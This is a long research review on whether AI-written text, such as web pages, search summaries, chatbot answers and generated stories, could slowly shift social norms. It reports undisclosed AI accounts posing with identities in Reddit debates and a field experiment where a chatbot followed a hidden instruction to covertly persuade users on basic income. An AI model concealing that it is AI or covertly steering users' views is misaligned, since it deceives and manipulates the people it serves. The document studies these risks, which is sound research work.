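A team of outside researchers also secretly entered AI accounts into debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers stopped the experiment after a backlash over its ethics. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release the AI comments.

The accounts concealed that they were AI but were open about their aims. More than two-thirds of their comments either adopted an identity or appealed to the other person's, and nearly all claimed some kind of authority. They cited outside sources more than human debaters did and drew less on personal experience.

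The experiment shows that undisclosed AI accounts can take part in live debates, which the swarm argument requires. It is weak evidence about ambient content, because the forum's members had asked for arguments and knew that each reply was an attempt to change their minds. An operator seeking slow drift would need accounts that post often about everyday experience and don't visibly try to persuade.

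### What the null results leave open

The studies of the IRA mostly measured the attitudes that are hardest to change. By late 2016, Americans had heard a lot about Trump and Clinton, and most had a party to guide them. Many people have no such guide when they first think about a household AI that listens to family arguments. Kalla and Broockman's findings on races without party labels are weak evidence that attitudes are easier to change when people lack that guide.

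The studies also did not measure people's beliefs about what others do or approve of, which a swarm would target first because a synthetic consensus works by changing them. Eady and colleagues asked for people's own positions and where they thought the candidates stood. Bail and colleagues note that they could not test for changes in trust in society or in how important people thought an issue was. The main comparisons lasted one month in one study and about six months in the other, which is short for a process that might take years.

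Proponents of the hidden-operator view can therefore say that nobody has tested their claim. That is a fair defence against the null results, but it doesn't support the claim. If they answer every null result by saying that researchers chose the wrong attitude or stopped too soon, no result could count against the claim.

Unsettled norms may also be harder to shift than this reply implies. People with no firm view on household AI may pay little attention to posts about it. If a few posts can easily change their views, a few opposing posts or a week with a real device can change them back. The most successful campaigns may have gone undiscovered, but so may those that failed completely. To support the claim, researchers would need to find an unsettled norm that shifted because a hidden operator pushed it, and neither the Chinese nor the Russian campaign provides one.

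## How much AI-written text people actually meet

AI-written text can't change a norm unless people read it. The most careful estimate is that AI had written or edited about a quarter of the longer pages on the public web by August 2026. Nobody has measured how much of what people read is text like this, but the closest available measures, such as how much of it appears in search results, suggest the share is smaller.

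### Counting AI-written pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public web archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center data essay, used English pages from the same archive. Dolezal and colleagues looked only at pages new to the Internet Archive. The marketing agency Graphite has tracked new articles since 2020, and Axios reports its results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

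| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and lists, early 2026 | about 50% |

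Newspapers contain much less AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. It detected AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local papers.

Much of the spread between estimates comes from mixing new pages with old ones that no chatbot wrote. When Bestvater and colleagues left out pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their figure rose from 10% to 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's notes on method, and those pages are not a random subset. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% may therefore be partly luck. Graphite's figure is higher still, perhaps because companies publish so many articles to attract visitors from search engines. Graphite counts only articles in which AI wrote or assisted with most of the text,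 so including those that AI lightly edited would raise its figure further.

The 24% and 10% figures both include old pages, so age can't explain the gap between them. The gap is also wider than it looks, because Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. They dropped pages with little text, such as menus and login screens, and say that without this filter their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages, which is still more than 10%. Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector but probably set it more strictly, since it flagged only about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of Visokay and colleagues' English-only pages from before 2022.

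### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Those early flags are almost all false alarms. A detector's specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it catches. If researchers know both, they can work back from the flagged share to the true one:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

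Suppose a detector with 98% specificity and 80% sensitivity flags 12% of pages. The true share of AI-written pages is (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.78, or 12.8%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, AI wrote about 128. The detector catches 103 of those and wrongly flags 17 of the other 872, for a total of 120 flagged pages.

Here the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out, but they often don't. With a specificity of 95.5%, the same 12% would mean a true share of 9.9%. With a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of only 50%, the true share would be 20.8%.

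Detectors' sensitivity is hard to measure because models keep changing. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that finds websites consisting mostly of machine-written text. It worked well on sites the researchers made with the website builder Wix in 2025. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, they made 67 new sites, and the system missed all of them. A commercial detector caught all 67, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000.

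Visokay and colleagues estimated specificity from 30 snapshots of the web from before 2022, when almost none of it was written by AI, and sensitivity from text of known origin. They used two detectors on pages containing English and one on the rest, and let the error rates change once after 2021. Most variations on this method gave between 22% and 24%. But in a small pilot that let specificity keep drifting, the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9% and 22%. The data did not show which version was right. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, so the 24% estimate depends on assuming that the false-alarm rate did not keep climbing.

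The trend is also uncertain. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. A steady flow of new AI articles would still raise the share among all pages, but it wouldn't obviously speed up the rise. AI text may have spread later to other kinds of pages, such as those for shops and local services.

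### Pages that few people visit

AI text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that depends on how many sites link to a site and how important those sites are. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, the European Union and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier. The bottom two tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

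Together, the two least central tiers account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, not much more than their 70.5% share of the pages. If links are a good measure of attention, these tiers receive much less than 70.5% of it.

PageRank can also represent the time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Over the whole period, that person would spend 30.2% of their time in the top tier, which holds 4.2% of pages. Visokay and colleagues describe how to weight their estimate this way but do not report the result. Their published figures imply a weighted estimate between about 16% and 21%, depending on the middle tiers.

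Readers return to favourite sites, follow links from friends and use apps rather than choosing pages at random. A Common Crawl sample also leaves out pages behind a login and many of the major social media platforms, and Visokay and colleagues excluded short posts because detectors work poorly on them. The estimates therefore apply to long public web pages, which for many people may be a small part of a day's reading.

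### What search engines show

Search results are closer to what people see. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite searched Google for 31,493 phrases in June 2025 and checked the articles on the first two pages of results with an AI detector. It classified 14% of them as AI-written, and 7% of those in first place. The share was lowest for food and news and highest for productivity and cryptocurrency. Graphite put the detector's false-alarm rate at 4.2% and its miss rate at 0.6%. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

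In the same year, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing. Sites with mostly machine-written text made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify, and at least one appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches. Both figures are minimums because the detector misses many newer sites. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. Graphite found a clearer penalty on Google, but it judged individual articles rather than whole sites, so the two results are hard to compare.

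How-to pages could plausibly carry an ambient detail. A page about a teenager's first phone might list "turn on location sharing" between choosing a case and setting a passcode. But people don't necessarily visit a page that ranks high in search results. Graphite did not measure traffic to AI-written articles and suspects that they get less than human-written ones.

The sites' operators also seem to expect few loyal readers. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of the mostly machine-written sites and 8.6% of the others. They traced 18 of the sites, on subjects such as eggs, to a single advertising account. Those 18 had published over 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Counts based on web crawls include such posts even if nobody has opened them.

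People also encounter AI text in search summaries and chatbots. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month, and around six in ten visited a search page with an AI summary. These summaries appeared in 18% of their 68,879 Google searches, according to TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did. In February 2026, 60% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they read these summaries at least sometimes. About half of adults now use chatbots, and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues.

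For many people, summaries and chatbots may already supply more AI text than web pages do. This text is also more likely to be read, because someone asked for each answer. Most of these answers are short and factual, though. A summary of bus times, for example, has no room for the incidental details that could influence attitudes, such as a father checking his phone.

### Fiction on request

Stories have more room for such details, and some people ask chatbots for a lot of them. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations that people had with two free chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to release. Another language model labeled 34% of the conversations as involving a request for fiction, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include roleplay and "what if" questions. Its labels closely matched the researchers'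 own on a sample of 300.

About 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. Even the lower figure may not hold for chatbot users in general. The service needed no account and had looser limits than ordinary ChatGPT, which may have attracted people who wanted a lot of text or material that other services block.

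Few of the stories were like the one about the cooking father. About 49% of the fiction conversations were fan fiction, and 27% were sexually explicit. One user revised a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington in more than 30 similar conversations, so the number of conversations overstates how many different scenes that user read. Many users also wrote long, detailed prompts, which left less for the model to fill in with its own defaults.

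Evidence about other kinds of AI fiction is thinner. Gupta and colleagues mention reports that some authors who publish through Amazon's Kindle service use AI to write faster. They also describe Google's Gemini Storybook, which makes ten-page illustrated books for children and adults, and Character.AI, where more than 20 million people a month chat with invented characters. There appears to be no published estimate of the AI-written share of the books and children's stories people read, or of the scripts for narrated videos. Web crawls would miss most of this material because it is inside apps, behind paywalls or in audio.

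### Private stories and shared ones

A parent who generates a bedtime story for one child chooses the subject, knows that a machine wrote it and can change anything that seems wrong. Nobody else reads the story, so it gives no evidence of what other families find normal. A published story gives weak evidence, since its author apparently thought the father's glance needed no explanation and readers didn't object. If a story's effect on norms depends on beliefs about other people, private stories should have a smaller effect than published ones.

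Private stories also receive no public criticism. A reviewer can complain that every father in a popular series spies on his daughter, and other parents may read the complaint. If a model writes a father like this into 100,000 private stories, each family sees him only once or twice, so none has reason to suspect a pattern. Cultivation requires only that the stories be similar, so private ones could still shift many people's attitudes in the same direction, and nobody could detect this by reading published stories.

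Heavy use by a few people can move a whole population's average attitude only slightly. Suppose 2% of adults read so many generated stories that their attitude to tracking shifted by half a standard deviation, a very large effect. The national average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. For wider drift, ordinary readers would have to read such stories regularly, and data on chatbot conversations can't show whether they do.

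### The exposure data that would settle it

The best evidence would come from a panel like Pew Research Center's, whose members let an app record their browsing. Researchers could save the text of each page, estimate how much of it AI wrote, and weight the result by reading time. They would also need records from chatbots, social media and e-readers, collected with the members' consent. Some of these records already exist. Gupta and colleagues note that Kindle's publishing service collects detailed data on what readers do and sometimes pays authors by the number of pages read. They also describe Karl Berglund's study of individual audiobook listeners, done through a deal with a leading audiobook company.

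Average exposure would not be enough, because a small group of heavy readers can raise the average while most people read almost no AI-written text. The researchers would need to report the typical person's exposure, separate private stories from shared ones, and count how often the relevant detail appeared. Suppose somebody reads 200 pages or stories a week, AI wrote 15% of them, and one in 500 of those AI-written pieces shows a parent casually tracking a child. That reader would meet about three such scenes a year. If real figures were that low, the case for drift in this norm would be very weak, even with AI text on a quarter of the web. If they were closer to three a week, low exposure would no longer be the main objection, and the argument would depend on how each scene affects the reader.

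Detectors alone may not be accurate enough to identify the AI-written text people read, particularly short passages and text from new models. AI companies could help by checking samples of the panel's reading against their logs of what their models wrote. That would still miss text from models that people run on their own computers.

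## Whether stories change beliefs when they make no argument

Someone who comes across three casual tracking scenes a week will drift in her attitudes only if the scenes affect her. Stories can change what people believe. The best field studies found that television and radio dramas affected how many children women had and what people said they would tell their own children. Almost all of this evidence comes from programmes that large audiences followed for months or years, and researchers have barely tested how AI-written stories affect readers.

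### Four ways a story could work

Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "transportation". Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe it in *I, ChatGPT* as a combined state of attention, emotion and imagery that the story prompts. Someone this absorbed has little attention left to dispute what the story implies, and little wish to stop to do so.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and found fewer passages that rang false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Most of these results are correlations, but in one experiment Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption,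 and this also weakened the beliefs the story implied.

The killing is central to that story, whereas the father's glance at his phone is a minor detail in the story of the girls' quarrel. A reader caught up in the quarrel is unlikely to argue about the phone, but she may not remember it either.

People also pick up incidental information from fiction. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing true and false statements about general knowledge, then a quiz. Readers repeated both the true and the false statements, and often thought they had known them before the experiment.

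Repetition can have an effect even when people are not absorbed in a story. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino showed in 1977 that people rate a plausible statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before. Paluck points out in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* that repeated exposure to a programme can also make an audience fond of it or bored with it.

The remaining possibility is that audiences treat characters as evidence about real people. Paluck suggests that listeners may infer a norm from what fictional characters do, because they often respond to characters much as they do to real peers.

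How worried anyone should be about AI text depends on whether stories change beliefs mainly through transportation, familiarity or inference about other people. Transportation requires a good story. Familiarity requires only many similar stories, which models produce easily. Inference about other people should be weaker when readers know that a machine invented a father in a story, unless they assume the machine learned about fathers from real ones.

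### Effects that grow after a delay

A reader who has just finished a story remembers that it was fiction and may discount its claims. Two weeks later, the reader may remember a claim but not its source. Appel and Richter (2007) tested this idea in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* by having 81 people read either a story containing true and false assertions about the real world or an unrelated story. The false assertions had a large effect on beliefs immediately and a larger one in a group that answered two weeks later. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs immediately after reading, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks.

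If norms behave the same way, a questionnaire given straight after a story would underestimate its effect, and the apparent fading in other persuasion studies might not fully apply to fiction. But 81 people is a small sample, and the story contained explicit false statements, whereas nobody in the tracking story says that most parents track their children.

Braddock and Dillard's (2016) meta-analysis of experiments on narrative persuasion found an average correlation of .17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, and .19 for attitudes. With two groups of equal size, these are differences of about 0.35 and 0.39 SD, more than ten times the effect of the average campaign advert in 2016. Part of the gap probably comes from the experimental setting. Participants read or watched the whole story because they were asked to, many of the stories were meant to persuade, and the questions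 usually followed soon afterwards.

### When a new channel arrives

Researchers can study television's effects outside the laboratory because it reached different places at different times. Rede Globo, Brazil's dominant network, began broadcasting in 1965, and its evening soap operas, called novelas, showed families much smaller than most viewers' own. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas and found that 72% of leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazil's fertility rate in 1970 was 5.8 children per woman.

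The novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning. Their families were small partly because a plot about four or five families becomes unmanageable if each has six children. The pattern could appear without anyone intending a message, which makes it a close precedent for the default habits of AI models. The precedent is imperfect, though, because several of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to spread new ideas about women, work and religion.

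Of 3,659 areas in Brazil, 4 received Globo's signal in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births in the same area before and after the signal arrived, and used the other areas to allow for the national decline in births. This method would be misleading if Globo had gone first to places where births were already falling faster. The researchers found no drop before the signal arrived, and an area's future coverage did not predict its current fertility. Governments had also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes that problem less likely.

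The published version of the study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), estimates that Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average rate. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a similar drop. Globo's arrival could explain about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

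A television signal brings news and advertisements as well as novelas, and it can keep people up late, so La Ferrara and colleagues looked for signs that the stories themselves mattered. Globo's rival SBT, which relied on Mexican and American imports, had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines. In areas with Globo's signal, the 20 most popular names for newborns included a main character's name 33% of the time, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. Only 47 of the 366 areas in the name comparison lacked the signal, and La Ferrara and colleagues call the evidence about content suggestive. But together these results are hard to explain if the novelas had no influence.

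The Brazilian census recorded births, not attitudes, so the results don't show that people changed their minds about what a normal family was. Some women may have wanted the comfortable life they saw on screen and worked out that it was cheaper with two children. The timing also looks more like a one-time drop than a gradual drift, because births fell soon after the television signal arrived and then stayed at a similar distance below the trend.

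*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) measured attitudes through interviews in 180 Indian villages in three successive years. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the second or third year, so the researchers could compare changes there with changes in the rest. After cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, found it less acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. An earlier version of the paper described some of these effects as equivalent to about five years of education.

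These results are less secure than the Brazilian ones. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of them from the original data and code, but found no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. They also found that the original paper had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. Interviewers had asked about a wife who takes household money and misuses it, not about a wife whose family fails to provide expected jewellery. Cable had its largest effect on answers to that question, and no effect on answers to three of the others. Without that question, the overall effect on tolerance of beating was smaller and only marginally significant.

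Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warn that the survey had little statistical power, which makes it more likely that a significant result is a fluke. Jensen and Oster have responded to the replication, according to a World Bank blog. Their finding may still be right for women with some schooling, but in Brazil the effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, so the two studies differ on who is most open to influence. Cable also brought dozens of kinds of programme at once, and the survey can't show which ones mattered.

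### What listeners in Rwanda would tell their children

Paluck's study has the strongest design because it randomly assigned who heard a story. In 2004, ten years after the Rwandan genocide, a nongovernmental organisation launched *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two fictional communities that represent Hutus and Tutsis. The characters state some of its lessons in speeches, as when a wise man explains to local leaders where violence comes from. They convey others only through their actions. For example, a boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love, ignore their neighbours' disapproval and start a youth coalition for peace.

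Paluck grouped 12 communities into six similar pairs, then randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. In each community, 40 adults gathered once a month for a year to listen to four 20-minute episodes. She then asked all 480 how far they agreed with a series of statements. The effects below are in probits, which are roughly standard deviations of the underlying tendency to agree.

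| Statement | Paluck's category | Effect of *New Dawn* |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | 0.04 |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | −0.15* |
| I would not tell my children to marry only within our group | Norm | 0.28* |
| We should speak up when we disagree | Norm | 0.29* |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | 0.22* |
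| It is not naive to trust | Norm | 0.14* |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | −0.10 |

*Statistically significant.

After a year of *New Dawn*, listeners were no more convinced that mixed marriages bring peace, but they were less likely to tell their children to marry within the group. Someone with a 50% chance of doing so would have had about a 40% chance after listening. Listeners also became more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate, which Paluck observed partly by giving each community a stereo and recording how its members agreed to share it.

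The speeches seem to have had no effect, while the behaviour that characters modelled did have one. This gives some support to the view that ambient details matter. But the beliefs had less room to change, since agreement that violence grows from small acts already averaged 3.62 out of 4. That doesn't explain every null result, because listeners agreed only moderately that bystanders to violence share responsibility, and *New Dawn* did not change that belief either.

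Paluck's norm category also includes items that are close to personal attitudes, such as what a parent would tell her children and whether people should speak up. Responses to the item most clearly about other people, whether there is mistrust in the community, did not change significantly. The usual summary, that the drama changed perceived norms but not personal beliefs, may therefore be too simple. *New Dawn* changed what people thought they should do, which is more relevant to attitude drift than a change in what they thought others do.

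The drama otherwise differs greatly from the case of the cooking father. Its writers built the love story to set an example, and mixed marriage was so central to the plot that listeners could hardly have missed it.

### Light entertainment and later votes

Italian entertainment television provides a test in which the programs had less of a message. Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels spread across the country in the early 1980s with foreign series, cartoons, quiz shows and sport. They carried no newscasts until 1991, and Berlusconi had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) examines whether places that received these channels earlier went on to vote differently.

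Researchers used the location and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset operated in 1985 to calculate how strong the signal was in each municipality, and how strong it would have been if Italy were flat. They then compared towns in the same small area with the same flat-country signal, where the remaining differences in actual signal came mostly from which hills happened to be in the way. After these adjustments, signal strength in 1985 did not predict how towns had voted in five elections from 1976 to 1992.

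A Mediaset television signal one standard deviation stronger raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect lasted through five elections and was still about one point in 2008. It had disappeared by 2013, when voters in the same places gave an extra half point to the Five Star Movement, a populist party led by a former comedian. These differences come from only about three extra years of viewing, because nearly all of Italy could receive Mediaset by 1990. Among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when the channels arrived, the effect was close to 10 points.

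This is the clearest case of apolitical entertainment having political consequences many years later. But viewers probably didn't absorb a political norm from quiz shows. People who grew up with Mediaset did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics and voluntary groups. Forza Italia was unusually popular among less educated and less engaged voters. Older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when newscasts favourable to Berlusconi began. For them, entertainment built the audience and the news may have persuaded it, much as the heart-warming tweets of Russian accounts attracted followers for divisive ones.

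The Italian results suggest that AI-written stories could have effects that a count of tracking scenes would miss. The stories could affect beliefs by replacing what children would otherwise have read, or by leading readers to trust a source that later takes a side.

### What the broadcasts had that AI text may lack

A typical novela had between 60 and 80 million viewers, and Globo spent around $125,000 on each episode. Viewers followed the same characters for months, whereas a family that asks a chatbot for a bedtime story usually gets a few pages about a character who never reappears. Heavy users of AI fiction, however, do return to the same characters.

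Audiences also shared these broadcasts. A woman in Rwanda who heard the young couple defy their leaders knew that the neighbours sitting beside her had heard it too. She could expect them to be more tolerant of a mixed marriage even if nobody's private beliefs had changed. A story generated for one child can't create this shared knowledge. Paluck thinks discussion and emotion played a part, though she did not vary either experimentally.

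However, Brazilians and Italians mostly watched at home, and cultivation research has found small correlations between beliefs and total viewing, whatever people chose to watch. AI stories might therefore still have some effect through familiarity alone. But none of the field studies separates the effect of familiarity from the appeal of a popular programme, so their effect sizes are better treated as an upper limit for AI text rather than as a forecast.

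### How readers respond to AI-written stories

Appel and colleagues gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words about a given character, such as a creative saleswoman, and gave ChatGPT the same 100 tasks. Then 380 readers each read one of the 200 stories. Readers were less transported by ChatGPT's stories but found them just as novel and entertaining. Appel and colleagues attribute the gap to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns, which help readers follow events from a character's point of view.

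If fiction persuades through transportation, this result suggests that AI stories persuade less. But the model was GPT-3.5, in September 2023, and the human writers were students working for course credit. Later models write far longer stories, and a habit such as using too few pronouns is easy to train away. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI passages with those of trained writers who imitated well-known authors. Expert readers preferred the human passages when the AI had only been prompted, but preferred the AI's once the researchers had trained it further on an author's complete works. The study measured style and quality, not absorption or belief, so whether current models transport readers as well as people do is still unsettled.

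Knowing that a story came from AI also matters. Appel and colleagues cite experiments in which readers were about 0.45 SD less transported by stories set in the present when a label attributed the same text to AI. Parents who generate a bedtime story know that AI wrote it, so by this mechanism it should affect them less than an unlabelled story would. A young child listening to the story may not know or care that it came from AI.

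One project has tested whether AI-written stories affect what people think. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with an American school district that was redrawing its zone boundaries. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn 2,480 comments from residents into 124 first-person stories, and people then checked and edited the stories. In a controlled experiment, stories built mostly from experiences produced more respect and trust than stories built mostly from opinions. Neither kind changed readers' positions on diversity in education.

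That fits the pattern from Rwanda, where a story could change how people treated one another without changing what they believed about an issue. But it is weak evidence about drift. The stories concerned a dispute that residents already cared about, and human editors had worked on them. The study compared two kinds of AI story and had no human-written version, so it could not show whether AI authorship made a difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also well behind the leading models by 2026.

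None of these experiments tests the effect of a detail that the story mentions without comment. Researchers could do so by giving people the same AI-written story with or without the father's glance at his phone, then asking two weeks later how many parents track their children and whether they should. But if the glance shifted readers' answers by 0.03 SD, as much as an average campaign advert, the experiment would need about 35,000 readers for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 380 readers, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or larger.

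## Whether small unnoticed effects of AI add up or fade

A story detail could shift readers' attitudes too little for any experiment to detect, but many such shifts could still matter if they added up. Whether they do depends on how quickly each one fades. The effect of a conversation with AI seems to shrink by about a fifth each week at first, though a small part can last for months. One field experiment tested eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot and found a very small shift, but participants saw the persuasive content so rarely that there was little to add up.

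### A simple model of accumulation

The ceiling described earlier for single stories also works week by week:

next week's shift = retained share × this week's shift + new effect

Suppose the stories a reader sees each week add 0.05 SD to her attitude, and she keeps 80% of her accumulated shift each week. Her shift is 0.05 SD after the first week, 0.09 after the second (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05) and 0.122 after the third. It approaches a ceiling of 0.25 SD, which is the weekly effect divided by the share she loses each week (0.05 / 0.2).

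| Retained each week | Shift after 8 weeks | Ceiling | Time to reach 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 3 weeks |
| 80% | 0.21 SD | 0.25 SD | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 0.34 SD | 1 SD | 45 weeks |
| 99% | 0.39 SD | 5 SD | 4.4 years |

The figure of 0.05 SD of new effect each week is invented, and probably far too large for passing details in stories. The ceiling of 5 SD is also unrealistic, since a population's average never moves that far. If people retained 99% of the accumulated effect each week, the new weekly effect would have to be much smaller, or shrink as readers got used to the stories.

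If the effects fade quickly, the total shift levels off early. A reader who retains 80% of the effect from one week to the next has almost finished shifting after three months, and another ten years of the same stories will hardly move her further. The shift can still matter because it lasts as long as she keeps reading. But on a graph it would look like a single step, as the fall in Brazilian births did after Globo's signal arrived. Attitudes would keep drifting for years only under other conditions, such as very slow fading, rising exposure, or people passing the shift on to one another.

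Short experiments are bad at showing whether small effects add up or fade. After eight weeks, readers who retain 95% of the attitude shift each week and readers who retain 99% would differ by only 0.05 SD, although the maximum shift is five times larger for the second group.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The nearest thing to a direct test is the field experiment that Kalla published with Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski in November 2026. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled. They used the chatbot for four weeks before the main experiment began, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

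- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might read that basic income was one idea for people in that position. Kalla and his colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into everyday conversations.

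The covert mentions shifted attitudes on a three-question index by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot argued (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If one of the questions had been a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert mentions would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, an effect the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

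One reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention. Other subjects would have been harder to raise. Questions about abortion, for example, made up 0.04% of conversations.

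The average over the whole group includes many people whom the persuasion never reached. To estimate the effect on the others, Kalla's team divided that average, 0.034 SD, by 0.51. The hidden instruction had raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. That is less than the 60% who encountered a mention, because some mentions didn't clearly take the assigned side. The division gives roughly 0.067 SD, and the researchers report 0.068. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who had no such conversation.

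Even 0.068 SD is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The mentions were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The researchers looked for accumulation in two ways and found none. Across seven weekly surveys, the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear increase. They also used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade them. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes shifted no more than those of the lowest third.

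These null results are weak evidence against accumulation. Accumulation requires repetition, but the covert group averaged only 1.2 persuasive conversations per person in eight weeks. If every such conversation had the same effect, each would have added about 0.03 SD. The people with the most openings would then have shifted only about 0.03 SD further than those with the fewest, and the confidence interval easily includes that difference. Each weekly estimate also had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, so the estimates could not have revealed a slow climb from zero to 0.034 SD.

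The effect may fade quickly. In a later analysis, the estimated effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 SD in the full sample. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

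The experiment also differs from the case of the cooking father in that the chatbot made short arguments, which the story does not. People had asked the chatbot for help with something else, so they had little reason to dwell on a remark about basic income, whereas readers of a story may be absorbed in it. The study covered one issue for eight weeks. Because the first effect was only 0.034 SD, the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

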